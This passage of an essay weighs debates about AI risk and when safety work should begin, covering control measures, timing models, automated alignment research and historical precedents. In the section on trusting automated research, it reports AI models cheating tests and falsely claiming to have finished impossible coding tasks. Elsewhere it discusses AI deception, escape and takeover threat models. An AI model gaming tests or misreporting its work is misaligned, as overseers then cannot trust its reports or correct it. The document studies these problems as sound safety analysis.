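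Their case against catastrophe depends on separating capability from power, meaning the ability to change one's environment. For people to lose control, AI would first have to become very capable and then turn that capability into power. Those who fear superintelligence mostly assume that a capable enough system will get the power, and so they concentrate on making sure it has the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop it from getting the power. They suggest methods that engineers already use:

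- audits before and after a company starts using a system
- live monitoring, with people stepping in when something looks wrong
- automatic cut-offs when a system crosses a safety limit
- giving each system only the access it needs for its task

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect dangerous systems to fail early. Suppose someone tells a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible, and it ignores traffic laws or tries to steal the paperclips. Its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone let it run a factory. A system that behaved well only until it became powerful would get past this check, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deception. They consider deception an important engineering problem, but think developers have advantages in solving it because they can examine a system's internals and use other AI to catch deception.

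#### How much the date matters to them

In a later guide on their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor say that their economic and safety arguments are largely separate. The economic argument is that firms and institutions adopt new technology slowly, however good it is. The safety argument is that people can control AI without solving alignment, and that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard". They say neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change how sympathetic anyone is to their view.

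By this account they resemble C, who doubts the danger whatever the date. They are also hard to place on a timeline. They decline to offer a scenario when *AI 2027* asks what the world will look like in 2035 or 2045, because they think such forecasts make sense only to someone who already expects superintelligence.

But the date does matter to Narayanan and Kapoor in another way. They agreed in the Asterisk essay that if strong AGI is developed and deployed within the next decade, their framework will have failed or stopped being useful. They also say they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. An early arrival would therefore change both their minds and B's, but for different reasons. B, who had always accepted the danger, would now think it urgent. Narayanan and Kapoor would have learned that they were wrong about how AI develops, and perhaps about how much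 power it can acquire.

Their safety argument also depends on their view that AI won't be meaningfully more capable than people using AI, except in a few areas like chess where speed is decisive. They predict, for example, that AI won't do much better than trained teams at forecasting elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If they are wrong, monitoring and audits will have to work against an AI that understands those safeguards better than their designers do.

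### The reply from the authors of AI 2027

The AI Futures Project's reply, whose writers include Scott Alexander, disputes this premise. Forecasters have kept improving since the 1980s, first when researchers identified superforecasters and then when platforms like Metaculus found better ways to combine predictions. The project sees no reason to think the best current teams have reached the limit of what is possible.

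Narayanan and Kapoor answer that Alexander has misunderstood them and that they never claimed evolution fixed a ceiling on human ability. In their view, people get better by using better tools, including AI, so an AI should always be compared with people who have one. This is a good answer as long as the people still contribute something. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that in chess, a person working with a computer can hardly do better than accept its moves.

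The two sides also disagree about how quickly people are adopting AI now. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and argues that the boldest users will set the pace. Narayanan and Kapoor point to an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but for tasks such as writing up dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Narayanan and Kapoor have the stronger argument, because a doctor who uses AI to check for mistakes still makes the decision.

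But the AI Futures Project's scenario depends mainly on how quickly AI companies, governments and armed forces adopt AI, and slow adoption by hospitals and insurers is little evidence about any of the three. AI companies face few rules about using their own models and have strong reasons to do so. Anthropic's account of how much of its code Claude now writes suggests that at least one of them has moved fast. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis.

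The sides are closer on control than they first appear. The AI Futures Project thinks monitoring and restricted access are valuable while AI is near human level, and might work indefinitely if AI never became much more capable. It expects them to fail against superhuman systems, much as a good password protects people from ordinary criminals but not from a foreign intelligence service. Even spy agencies with excellent computer security have to worry about whether their own staff are loyal. So the sides disagree here mostly about how capable AI will become, whenever that happens.

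They also disagree about what to do with a risk that nobody can measure. Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if further research might show that it is really zero. They compare catastrophic misalignment to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth until better measurements settled the matter. They say nuclear war is different because more observation is unlikely to tell us whether it will happen. The AI Futures Project replies that forecasters can't agree about nuclear war either. On Metaculus, a quarter of them put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 at 16% or less, and another quarter put it at 40% or more. The project adds that in early 2020 some people dismissed a global pandemic as too speculative to plan for.

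The AI Futures Project is right that uncertainty about a risk is no reason to treat it as zero, but Narayanan and Kapoor don't quite do that. They want governments to fund more research on the risk and to prefer policies that help no matter who turns out to be right. They oppose using probabilities with no solid basis to justify restricting people's freedom.

Narayanan and Kapoor say that Alexander's list of the main disagreements is quite different from theirs. Self-improving AI is central for him, but they barely mention it, because they think the obstacles to powerful AI lie outside the technology and better design can't remove them. The book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* warns about the dangers of superintelligence, and its companion page *But experts don't all agree about the risks!* attributes disagreement among experts to the immaturity of the field. AI companies can grow more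 capable systems without understanding how they work, so immaturity is less reassuring here than it usually is. Physicists who still disagreed about the structure of matter couldn't have built an atomic bomb. The field's immaturity may explain why experts can disagree so widely about the risks, but it doesn't explain why a particular expert ends up on one side. It should also produce a wide range of predictions about when transformative AI will arrive.

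### Optimism about alignment and optimism about control

People who think AI will be safe whatever the date tend to rely on one of two arguments. Some, including several of the researchers Vael Gates interviewed, expect researchers to solve alignment in the normal course of their work. Narayanan and Kapoor think developers can manage without solving it. In the Asterisk essay they agree with Kokotajlo and Lifland that alignment is unsolved and that AI systems will continue to be misaligned, often in ways that tests miss. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that people should treat every system as possibly misaligned and never give it enough power to cause a catastrophe.

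In their conversation, Cotra and Narayanan agree about where AI is heading but disagree about the danger. Cotra describes a world in which human chief executives are in charge only on paper, because any firm that doesn't let AI make its decisions loses to one that does. Narayanan replies that we are "definitely headed for that world" but that he isn't sure it's a safety risk. He compares running a firm without AI making the decisions to running one today without the internet.

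He does expect it to take decades, whereas Cotra sees a good chance that it takes only a few years. He adds that it is premature to think about companies run entirely by AI and that people can think differently about safety at that stage, so this part of his view is an argument for waiting. Jotwell, which reviews legal scholarship, similarly reads the original essay as claiming that anything done today about superintelligence would turn out to target the wrong thing. It notes that this objection applies only to the more aggressive safety laws.

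Narayanan's optimism also depends on getting warnings. He would assume that every model can escape and copy itself, and would rather have weak models spread first, so that society builds up something like an immune system. Cotra doubts this would be enough. If AI systems are misaligned in similar ways and are collectively very powerful, they might cooperate, and then people couldn't rely on some to keep the others in check.

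Cotra asked him to imagine finding that staff inside the AI companies increasingly deferred to AI, which led teams, handled procurement and moved large sums of money. He said this would substantially change his views on much of what they had discussed. She also asked what he would do if a trial showed that AI could talk secondary-school students through making smallpox. He hoped testing would reveal the problem earlier, and he would prefer tighter controls on the materials. But he could see a case for some kind of pause if it would really keep the ability from attackers.

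### Slow change and early harm

Cotra's argument suggests that people who expect AI to transform the world slowly should be fairly relaxed. The journalist Derek Thompson is a counterexample. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) asks whether AI is a normal technology. According to Kapoor and Narayanan's response, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute), he accepts their view that AI will change the labour market slowly. But he is so concerned about cyberattacks, biological weapons and unforeseen dangers that he thinks governments may have to stop companies from releasing some products.

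Kapoor and Narayanan concede in reply that their argument about slow adoption doesn't apply to misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for firms to retrain staff or for regulators to approve anything. They agree that schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk. These harms fall well short of extinction, but they could come long before AI has much effect on the economy.

They disagree with Thompson mostly about the remedy. They would spend heavily on finding weaknesses in computer systems and on screening orders for biological materials. They think restricting new models would gain only a few months before freely available models caught up, and that governments would then need increasingly severe controls to keep the restrictions working.

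Even so, in the Asterisk essay they join the *AI 2027* authors in calling for more alignment research, independent audits of leading models, protection for whistleblowers and a ban on letting current AI run critical systems by itself. Both sides also want governments to watch for any company trying to hide a rapid jump in capability. Neither side proposes waiting to take these steps, although their dates for strong AGI are decades apart.

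## Models of when safety work should begin

A late median date doesn't by itself justify waiting. Someone who expects advanced AI in 2047, and plans to have safety work ready that year, is accepting an even chance that AI arrives first. A simple formula makes this choice explicit:

Latest safe start = arrival date at the chosen risk tolerance − lead time

Risk tolerance here means the highest chance a person will accept that AI arrives before the safety work is finished. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, researchers gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. If the work takes 15 years, someone who accepts a 10% chance of being late should have started in 2012, while someone who accepts a 50% chance can wait until 2032.

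| Lead time | Latest start, accepting a 10% chance of being late | Latest start, accepting a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2022 | 2042 |
| 15 years | 2012 | 2032 |
| 50 years (McAleese's guess for alignment) | 1977 | 1997 |

These dates are illustrative, because nobody knows the lead time. But they show that two people can accept the same forecast and the same lead time and still disagree by twenty years about when to begin.

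People's tolerance for being late should depend on how dangerous they think it would be for AI to arrive before the safety work is ready. Suppose three people have identical timelines and will each accept at most a 2% chance of catastrophe from starting too late. The first thinks such an arrival would have a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe, so this person can accept only a 10% chance of being late and should have started in 2012. The second puts the danger at 4%, can accept a 50% chance of being late, and can wait until 2032. The third puts it at 1% and would stay under the limit even if certain to be late, so the formula gives this person no start date. People with the same timelines can therefore disagree about when to start because they disagree about the danger.

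The formula assumes that safety work is a single job that is useless until it is finished. But partial results may help, so starting now may still be useful even if the formula gives a start date of 2012. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns, however, that many preparations may not mature in time if human-level AI arrives by 2029. Above all, the formula ignores diminishing returns. The first ten researchers on a problem usually achieve more than the tenth group of ten, which is a reason to start early and spread the work over many years.

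### A rule for waiting

The argument for deferring safety work depends on that work becoming more productive as advanced AI gets closer. That gain has to be weighed against the chance that advanced AI arrives during the wait.

Suppose advanced AI arrives at a constant yearly rate h, and a unit of safety work grows more productive at rate g. A unit of work done t years from now will achieve e^(gt) times as much as one done today, but only if AI hasn't already arrived, and the chance of that is e^(−ht). Compared with a unit done today, its expected value is:

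e^(gt) × e^(−ht) = e^((g − h)t)

This rises with t, which makes waiting worthwhile, only while g exceeds h. If AI has an even chance of arriving within T years, h is the natural logarithm of 2 (about 0.693) divided by T. An even chance within 24 years, as in the 2023 survey, gives an h of about 2.9% a year, and an even chance within five years gives about 13.9%.

For an example of g, take 5% a year, the return above inflation that Hanson used for money saved and spent on the problem later:

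| Even chance of AI within | h | Value of a unit of work after waiting ten years (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 0.7% | 1.54 |
| 24 years | 2.9% | 1.24 |
| 12 years | 5.8% | 0.93 |
| 5 years | 13.9% | 0.41 |

In a version of the rule without exponentials, waiting is worthwhile only if safety work will become twice as productive before the median date, by which AI has an even chance of arriving. At 5% growth a year, productivity takes about 14 years to double, so waiting makes sense to someone whose median is 24 years away but not to someone whose median is 12 years away. Under this rule, B would change sides because of a forecast.

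This too is only an illustration. A constant rate fits the survey's early years quite well, since 2.9% a year implies an 11% chance by 2027, close to the 10% researchers gave. But it doesn't fit Hanson's view that AI will advance in many small steps. Under that view, h would be close to zero for decades, and waiting would look much better.

The rule's biggest omission is again diminishing returns. It treats each unit of work separately, so following it can mean putting every unit off to the same late year, when there would be far too much work to do well at once. Even when g exceeds h, some work should happen now because the first units take so little effort and are so useful. The rule also takes g as given, although safety work becomes more productive partly because earlier researchers found out what to work on and trained their successors.

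In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (2022), Cook and Corlouer built a fuller model for funders that includes diminishing returns, capital growth and uncertainty about when AGI will arrive. They tentatively concluded that funders should spend at least 5% of their capital on AI risk each year, and in some cases up to 35%. The actual rate was at most 3%. In most cases, the best schedule did only 5% to 15% better than spending just the interest, so a funder who got the timing somewhat wrong would lose little.

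*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* also models a possible "fire alarm" shortly before AGI arrives. A philanthropist who hears it learns the arrival date and wants to spend all their remaining money. A reliable alarm makes saving more attractive, and B is in effect counting on one, though it would be of little use to anyone whose work takes fifteen years.

### Early work to build the field, later work on specifics

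Ord argued in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) that different kinds of safety work gain or lose very different amounts from waiting. His main reason for leaving work until later is what he calls nearsightedness. The further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take or what would help. Someone might spend a decade on making self-improving AI safe and then learn that the greatest danger lay elsewhere, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway.

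Other kinds of work are worth more early on:

- **Course setting:** if people are preparing for the wrong risk, finding out sooner leaves more time on the right one.
- **Self-improvement:** training, better management and political influence keep paying off for as long as they last.
- **Growth:** recruits can bring in more recruits, and money can earn a return. An hour of early movement building could well produce a hundred hours of work later.

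Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later, while work on growth or direction could have ten times as much value. If "later" means about thirty years, a tenfold gain means a g of about 7.7% a year. Ord used a survey that gave human-level AI a 50% chance by 2040, which implies an h of 2.7%. With those dates, the waiting rule supports his view of specific research, but it would not if the median were less than nine years away.

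Ord would therefore have spent the following decade deciding what to work on, recruiting, training people and building up money and influence, and left most technical research for the decades after that. He made exceptions for early research that shows whether a risk is credible, or that makes the subject academically respectable enough to attract many more researchers. He also thought it would be hard to keep a movement going if everything stayed abstract.

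Ord's 2014 position on technical research is close to the deferral argument. But Ord thought building a field was among the best things to do first, while Hanson thought it crazy to build one far in advance. In Ord's model, the people who would otherwise be waiting work on producing better-placed successors.

### Why uncertain dates favour some research now

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, accepted most of Ord's argument but added that we don't know which date we are preparing for. If AI arrives in 2080, several generations of researchers will have had a chance to work on its safety, but if it arrives in ten years, only people working today can help. An early arrival may be unlikely, but very little work will have gone into preparing for it, so each extra researcher could make more difference.

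To put numbers on this, he compared "AI soon" (within 20 years) with "AI later" (20 to 70 years away). He assumed that nobody knows even roughly how hard either problem is. On that assumption, each doubling of effort adds about the same chance of success, whether a field grows from 10 researchers to 20 or from 100 to 200. One extra researcher is then worth ten times as much in a field a tenth of the size.

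He collected estimates from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, eight for the relative likelihood and five for each of the others:

| Quantity | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of AI soon, relative to AI later | 0.22 | 0.17 to 1.7 |
| Relevance of today's work to AI soon, relative to AI later | 1.5 | 0.5 to 3 |
| Total work that AI later will receive, relative to AI soon | 10 | 1.4 to 30 |
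| Work already done on AI later, relative to AI soon | 3 | 1 to 10 |

One of his models counts only the direct value of research. Multiplying the first three medians gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10, or about 3.3. Extra work to prepare for AI arriving soon was therefore about three times as valuable as extra work to prepare for AI arriving later, even though later arrival was over four times as likely.

Cotton-Barratt's other model makes the opposite assumption about growth, that work now attracts more work in the future. If someone raises the total work done on a problem by 1%, the total stays 1% higher from then on. The value of working on each scenario then depends on how likely it is and how little work it has received so far. Multiplying the relative likelihood of AI arriving soon (0.22) by its relative neglect (3) gives 0.66, so preparing for AI that arrives later is about 1.5 times as valuable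 as preparing for AI that arrives soon. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie somewhere between the two models.

The results are very sensitive to the estimates. Combining everyone's lowest figures in the direct model gives 0.12, and combining the highest gives 153. He concluded only that neither kind of work beats the other by several orders of magnitude and that people were perhaps neglecting the possibility that AI arrives soon. He favoured starting technical research for an early arrival at once, while those preparing for a late arrival concentrated on attracting attention and researchers.

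Forecasts have changed a great deal since 2015. In the latest one, AI researchers give a 50% chance of HLMI by 2042, well within 20 years, so AI soon is now at least as likely as AI later. Setting the ratio of likelihoods to 1 and keeping the other medians raises the results to 15 and 3, and both models favour AI soon. But the other medians have surely changed too. Much of the safety research since 2015 has been about systems like the ones companies are building now, so AI soon is probably no longer the neglected problem.

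Cotton-Barratt also noticed a social reason for neglecting early arrival. If someone correctly estimates a 1% chance that AI will arrive soon, then in most of the 99% of cases where it doesn't, the chance will look like zero in hindsight. It is hard to ask people to spend twenty years on work that will probably seem like a waste of time.

#### Ord's later view

Ord returned to the subject in March 2026 in *Broad Timelines*, published by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. His median for transformative AI is now 2038, and his 80% interval runs from three to a hundred years away. He rejects responding to this much uncertainty by choosing whichever credible date is most convenient, like a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. He also rejects waiting for the uncertainty to go away, because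 it probably won't until transformative AI is nearly here.

Like Cotra, the policy researcher Helen Toner has noticed how much forecasts have shortened, and Ord draws on her account. Before ChatGPT, people who expected advanced AI in 10 to 20 years argued that preparation should start immediately because it could take a long time. Many people with "long" timelines now expect human-level AI within that time, so by that argument they should favour starting preparation now.

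Ord wants governments and academics to do more to prepare for an early arrival. But he suspects that people already working on AI risk focus too much on an early arrival and undervalue projects that take five years or more, such as founding a research field or training students. A book, for example, takes about five years to have a real impact. He gives transformative AI about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within that time, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. If someone's best option would take five to ten years to produce results, he guesses that it is still the best about half the time after accounting for AI timelines.

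In an August 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, he agreed that there are good reasons to prefer work aimed at the early arrival of transformative AI, because it is more concrete and more neglected, but he still argued for a balanced portfolio.

### Which dates to prepare for

People who work on AI risk often say they should focus on scenarios in which transformative AI arrives early, because those scenarios are the most dangerous and the fewest people will have prepared for them. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) challenges this by comparing worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. "Leverage" is how much good a person's work would do if a given scenario came true, regardless of its likelihood.

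For work on preventing an AI takeover, leverage is the reduction in risk multiplied by how good the future would be without a takeover. Saving a future is worth less if a small group of people then seizes control of it. Two contributors, Mia and Will, estimated how good each future would be by multiplying four probabilities:

- that fewer than 20 people don't end up controlling nearly everything
- that the world avoids other catastrophes, such as war or engineered pandemics
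- that people with good enough values have some power
- that those people aren't then misled, locked into a mistake or unable to bargain with everyone else

For 2035, Mia's figures were 80%, 96%, 65% and 55%, which multiply to 0.27.

| AI research fully automated by the end of | Mia | Will |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

Will is far more pessimistic overall, mainly because he thinks people with good enough values are much less likely to have power. But both give 2035 the highest value. They think a sudden transition in 2027 would make it easier for a few people to seize control, while by 2045 China would be more likely to lead, and they consider extreme concentration of power more likely under Chinese leadership. (Mia's four probabilities for 2045 actually multiply to 0.16, not 0.14. That would make the 2035 future about 75% more valuable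 than the 2045 one, instead of 93%.)

By these estimates, a future without a takeover is worth 29% to 54% more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one. Someone who could lower the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would need to lower it by roughly 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 one to do as much good. Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well have that much more influence on the risk in the 2027 scenario. Funders probably don't, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully before the end of 2027, with so little time to set up organisations or train researchers.

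The decision should also depend on how likely each scenario is. Suppose a researcher could reduce the risk by twice as much in the 2027 scenario as in the 2035 one. After adjusting for the difference in value between the scenarios, the researcher has 1.3 to 1.55 times as much leverage in 2027. If the 2035 scenario is twice as likely, it is still the better one to target.

Forethought advises experienced people to work directly on takeover risk now, with early arrival of transformative AI in mind, and funders to prepare for dates closer to 2035. It advises people trying to improve the future in other ways, for example by making coups harder, to think about 2045, because someone is more likely to have prevented a takeover by then.

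Preparation for AI that arrives in 2045 would have to start well before then, because some of the work that is most useful if AI arrives late takes a long time to pay off. The note's examples include outreach to students, support for junior politicians and helping AI safety research develop in China. It also cites annual growth of 10% to 25% in the effective altruism community, the source of much of the concern about AI risk. If that growth continued, the community would have about 2 to 6 times as many resources in 2035 as in 2027, and 6 to 55 times as many in 2045. Sustaining it would require recruitment and fundraising in the meantime.

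The figures are too rough to rely on heavily. Forethought calls the work a rough research note, describes many of the probabilities as "illegible guesses", and admits that estimates made on another day could have put 2027 first. The figures also depend heavily on opinions about Chinese and American politics that many readers won't share. The argument that a person should consider what kind of future they would be saving doesn't depend on the exact figures.

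### Research that takes years in sequence

All these models measure work in researcher-years or dollars, so a hundred people working for one year can replace ten people working for ten years. Ord was already uneasy about this because deep research might have many stages that must be done in order, just as a builder can't start the second storey of a skyscraper before the first is up. But he was less certain of this than of his other points, and the business examples he knew of involved a couple of years at most.

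Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thinks the alignment research that must be done in sequence could take decades. In *A note about differential technological development*, he imagines that alignment requires 1,000 person-years of research. 180 researchers could finish 900 of them in five years by working on separate projects. The other 100 person-years consist of four problems that each take 25 years of continuous thought, however many people work on them.

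In this example, the work would take 25 years whether 40 researchers did it or 4,000. If AGI is 26 years away, anything that brings it two years closer is a "death sentence", even if it completes the other 900 person-years of work. Soares invented the example, but he does believe that time for work that must be done in sequence is a key resource for alignment. He says that fields often start with subtly bad concepts, which only a new generation can replace, and that three rounds of this can't happen in five years.

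If Soares is right, waiting until there are a hundred times as many researchers doesn't help with the hardest part. That part takes a minimum amount of time that money can't reduce, so theoretical work on how minds and goals function should start now, and experiments on particular systems can come later. This would nearly reverse Ord's advice. Soares thinks this kind of theory deserves far more effort than it gets, but he is too pessimistic about it to want everyone to work on it.

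One reader objected that his examples come from mathematics and theoretical physics, and that engineers can work in parallel much more easily, as wartime technology shows. The reply was that alignment isn't yet an engineering problem, because nobody knows what solving it would involve even in principle. Another reader doubted that safety requires a complete theory. Practical techniques might be enough to keep current systems safe, and those systems could then help develop techniques for the next ones, as long as capabilities don't advance faster than the techniques.

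A third asked whether building AGI also takes years of work that must be done in sequence. If it does, the same limits would delay the danger. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* considers how such limits could slow or prevent an explosion in technological progress after AI takes over research. But it adds that automation could speed up research in ways other than adding researchers, for example if each AI system quickly becomes better at judging which ideas to pursue.

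Soares's argument is strongest if safety needs new concepts and AGI mostly needs more computing power and engineering. It matters much less if both need about the same amount of patient thought. His example shows why the distinction is important, but it isn't evidence that the sequence takes 25 years instead of the two or so that Ord found in business.

### Leaving the work to AI systems

A newer argument for waiting is that AI systems will soon be able to do most of the safety research themselves. A company could run as many copies as its computers allow, and each could work much faster than a person. That speed might shorten even research in which problems must be solved one after another. A system that thinks fifty times faster than a person would do 25 years of continuous thinking in six months, unless the research has to wait for slow experiments.

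Most people who make plans of this kind aren't trying to justify delay. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith argues that automating this research may be necessary because human researchers are slow and scarce. If AI is accelerating its own development while safety still depends on them, they will probably run out of time. He suggests aiming first for AI that can safely do alignment research as well as the best human experts, which he thinks is much easier than building a safe superintelligence. Any AI capable of taking control from people would probably also be capable of that research, so somebody should have such a system before a disaster, but the difficulty is getting it to do the work honestly and well.

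How difficult research is to hand over depends on how easily people can check the results. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about experimental research, where people have a good record of telling sound work from unsound. He is more worried about conceptual research, which, like philosophy, people can evaluate only by thinking about it. Soares's long sequences are mostly conceptual, so the research that may need to start earliest is also the hardest to hand over.

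AI systems can already find ways to reduce known alignment problems when success is easy to measure. In an experiment reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), they looked for training methods to reduce ten such problems, including deception and flattery. Their best methods significantly reduced each problem, largely preserved the models' general abilities and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced researchers each had up to eight hours to design a method, and their methods did less well. Giving the AI systems the researchers' ideas as a starting point didn't improve the results.

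Giving people eight hours and one attempt is a weak test of what they can do. Every problem also had public benchmarks, so the AI systems could try a method, check the score and improve. The results are still good evidence for B that some of today's work will soon take very little effort. A researcher trying to lower a model's score on a known deception test might reasonably postpone the project for a year or two.

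*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a related choice about timing. A developer can pause once, for a fixed period, and switch its computing power from making AI more capable to making it safe. In one version, the pause lasts 12 months and safety knowledge grows 2.16 times as fast as usual. If the developer pauses later, it has stronger models to help with the research. An earlier pause makes more of the remaining development safer, but its findings lose more of their value by the time people build a much more advanced model. The comparison leaves out learning that depends on the passage of time, which is the kind Soares worries about.

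Bostrom (2026) finds that in many versions of his model, the best strategy is to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. He considers only the interests of people alive today, whom delay harms because they will otherwise die of old age or disease. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition. This plan relies heavily on what people can learn during the short pause, and he warns that a badly managed pause could do more harm than good.

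#### Trusting the research

Before anyone can rely on AI systems to make their successors safe, they need to know whether the systems' safety research is correct. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that this research could be badly wrong even if the systems aren't trying to deceive anyone. They examine a plan in which each generation of AI helps people judge whether the next is safe. Such a plan needs a long run of correct judgements. If each judgement independently has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that ten in a row are right is about 60%.

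Errors in research done by AI may be especially hard for reviewers to spot. Developers train AI partly on human approval, so the errors that remain tend to be ones people don't notice. AI systems also make unfamiliar mistakes. One might name a test file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Some current failures are much cruder. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time when Anthropic gave it impossible coding tasks. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished impossible coding tasks in 29% of samples.

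Bowkis and colleagues also worry about how people will combine the evidence. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a new model is safe, and each has an even chance of missing a hidden problem. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about 1 in 1,000. If all ten rely on the same mistaken assumption, that chance is close to 1 in 2. Papers written by copies of one AI system are likely to share assumptions.

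Human researchers also make mistakes, sometimes for decades. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible "aether", until experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity led them to give it up. People who wrongly conclude that a powerful AI is safe may not get the same chance to correct themselves.

The objection doesn't mean that automated research will fail. Bowkis and colleagues want people to make it work, and researchers can begin most of their proposals with current models. One is to give AI systems the records of research projects that finished after the systems' training data ends, and see whether they reach the right conclusions. Another is to have non-experts use AI to judge work that only experts can normally evaluate, then compare their verdicts with the experts'. In a third, one team has an AI hide errors in a collection of papers, and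 another team tries to find them.

Developing ways to check automated alignment research can greatly increase the value of that research. If this work raised the chance that the research is trustworthy from 50% to 60%, it would increase the research's expected value by a fifth, however much research there was. The checks also take time to develop and have to be ready before AI systems take over the research, so even a funder who plans to leave nearly all alignment research to AI would have to pay for this work first.

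## Cases of starting early and of waiting for warning signs

Models of when safety work should begin depend on assumptions about how much early work helps and how reliably people notice warnings. Past cases offer some evidence on both. In 2015 Katja Grace, who later led the AI Impacts surveys, studied two cases for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) because people often cited them as successful preparation for a dangerous technology.

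Grace asked Alexander Berger, of the charity evaluator GiveWell, what made AI safety work look unpromising to him. AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* (2016) lists six features that came out of this and similar discussions. The danger is unlike earlier ones, few eminent scientists worry about it, and predicting it takes complicated reasoning. The remedies are of little use if the danger isn't real, people get few chances to learn from mistakes, and the work starts at least fifteen years before the danger arrives. Very few successful efforts seem to have all six. But that would justify pessimism only if many such efforts had failed, and people may hardly ever have tried.

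### Szilárd and the atomic bomb

In 1934, eleven years before the first atomic bomb, the physicist Leó Szilárd patented the nuclear chain reaction. He wanted the British government to keep the patent secret. The War Office turned him down, but the Admiralty accepted the patent in 1936, after he explained that the process could help make bombs thousands of times more powerful than ordinary ones.

The patent achieved very little, and the historian Alex Wellerstein explains why in Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*. Szilárd's chain reaction needed a nuclear process that nobody knew of until physicists discovered fission, the splitting of heavy atoms, in late 1938. Szilárd had imagined something quite different, and he planned to start his experiments with iridium, fifteen places away from uranium in the periodic table. Wellerstein thinks other scientists may have been right to see him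 as a bit of a crank in 1934. Szilárd's early technical work was badly aimed because nobody yet knew how the dangerous technology would work, which is the same reason people give for deferring AI safety work.

But when news of fission came, five years of thinking had prepared Szilárd better than anyone to see what it meant. He quickly set up an experiment to check that fission released enough neutrons, and he persuaded physicists in America, Britain and Denmark not to publish on chain reactions. Frédéric Joliot-Curie in France refused. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises Grace's study, the paper he published led several world powers to start nuclear weapons programmes. MIRI thinks Szilárd's efforts probably slowed the German programme, though it fell far behind the American one for other reasons.

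Szilárd is most famous for the letter he and Albert Einstein sent to President Roosevelt in 1939. Wellerstein doubts that the letter did much to change when the bomb was built. It led to a small committee that paid for feasibility experiments, but by about 1941 the Americans thought a bomb was probably too difficult to justify the effort. A British report changed their minds, and the project to build a bomb began in earnest in late 1942. Wellerstein considers the secrecy campaign more important than the letter, because it gave physicists a system for reviewing papers before publication, which the government later built on.

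This record fits Ord's advice from 2014 quite well. The specific technical work was nearly useless, but having someone prepared to act quickly was valuable. Szilárd's case also shows that even a clear signal may leave little time to act. The first bomb came about six and a half years after the discovery of fission, and not everyone recognized the signal immediately. Enrico Fermi, who helped build the first reactor with Szilárd in 1941 and 1942, was among the physicists who in 1939 thought fission bombs were too speculative to worry about much.

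AI Impacts calls Szilárd's patent a reasonably good match for AI safety work, since the danger was new and other scientists took little interest for at least five years. It is unclear how far off he thought the bomb was. A larger difference is that he mostly wanted his own side to take the technology seriously before Germany did, which is closer to trying to win a race than to making a technology safe. Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, and several of the scientists later pushed for international control of nuclear weapons, which is closer to what people worried about AI want. Support for international control collapsed when relations with the Soviet Union worsened.

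### The Asilomar conference

The second case is better evidence for waiting. In the early 1970s biologists learned to combine DNA from different organisms. Yi (2025) dates the first safety worries to the summer of 1971, when a student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford was planning to put DNA from a tumour virus into bacteria. Berg put the experiment on hold. In 1973 a new method made such work much easier, and in July 1974 a committee under Berg called for a voluntary moratorium on some experiments. In February 1975 scientists met at Asilomar in California, ended the moratorium and agreed on safety rules, which became the basis of official American guidelines in 1976.

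Grace (2015) reports in *The Asilomar Conference* that everybody observed the moratorium, including people who disagreed with it, and that companies followed the guidelines voluntarily. The response took about five years from the first worries and seems to have needed no long preparation. Grace found no evidence that anyone had foreseen the technology many years ahead, and David Baltimore, one of the organisers, said that participants spent little time on dangers more than five years away. Nobody had researched how to make recombinant DNA safe in the 1950s, though earlier discussion of bioethics and a 1973 meeting on tumour viruses helped to make people concerned.

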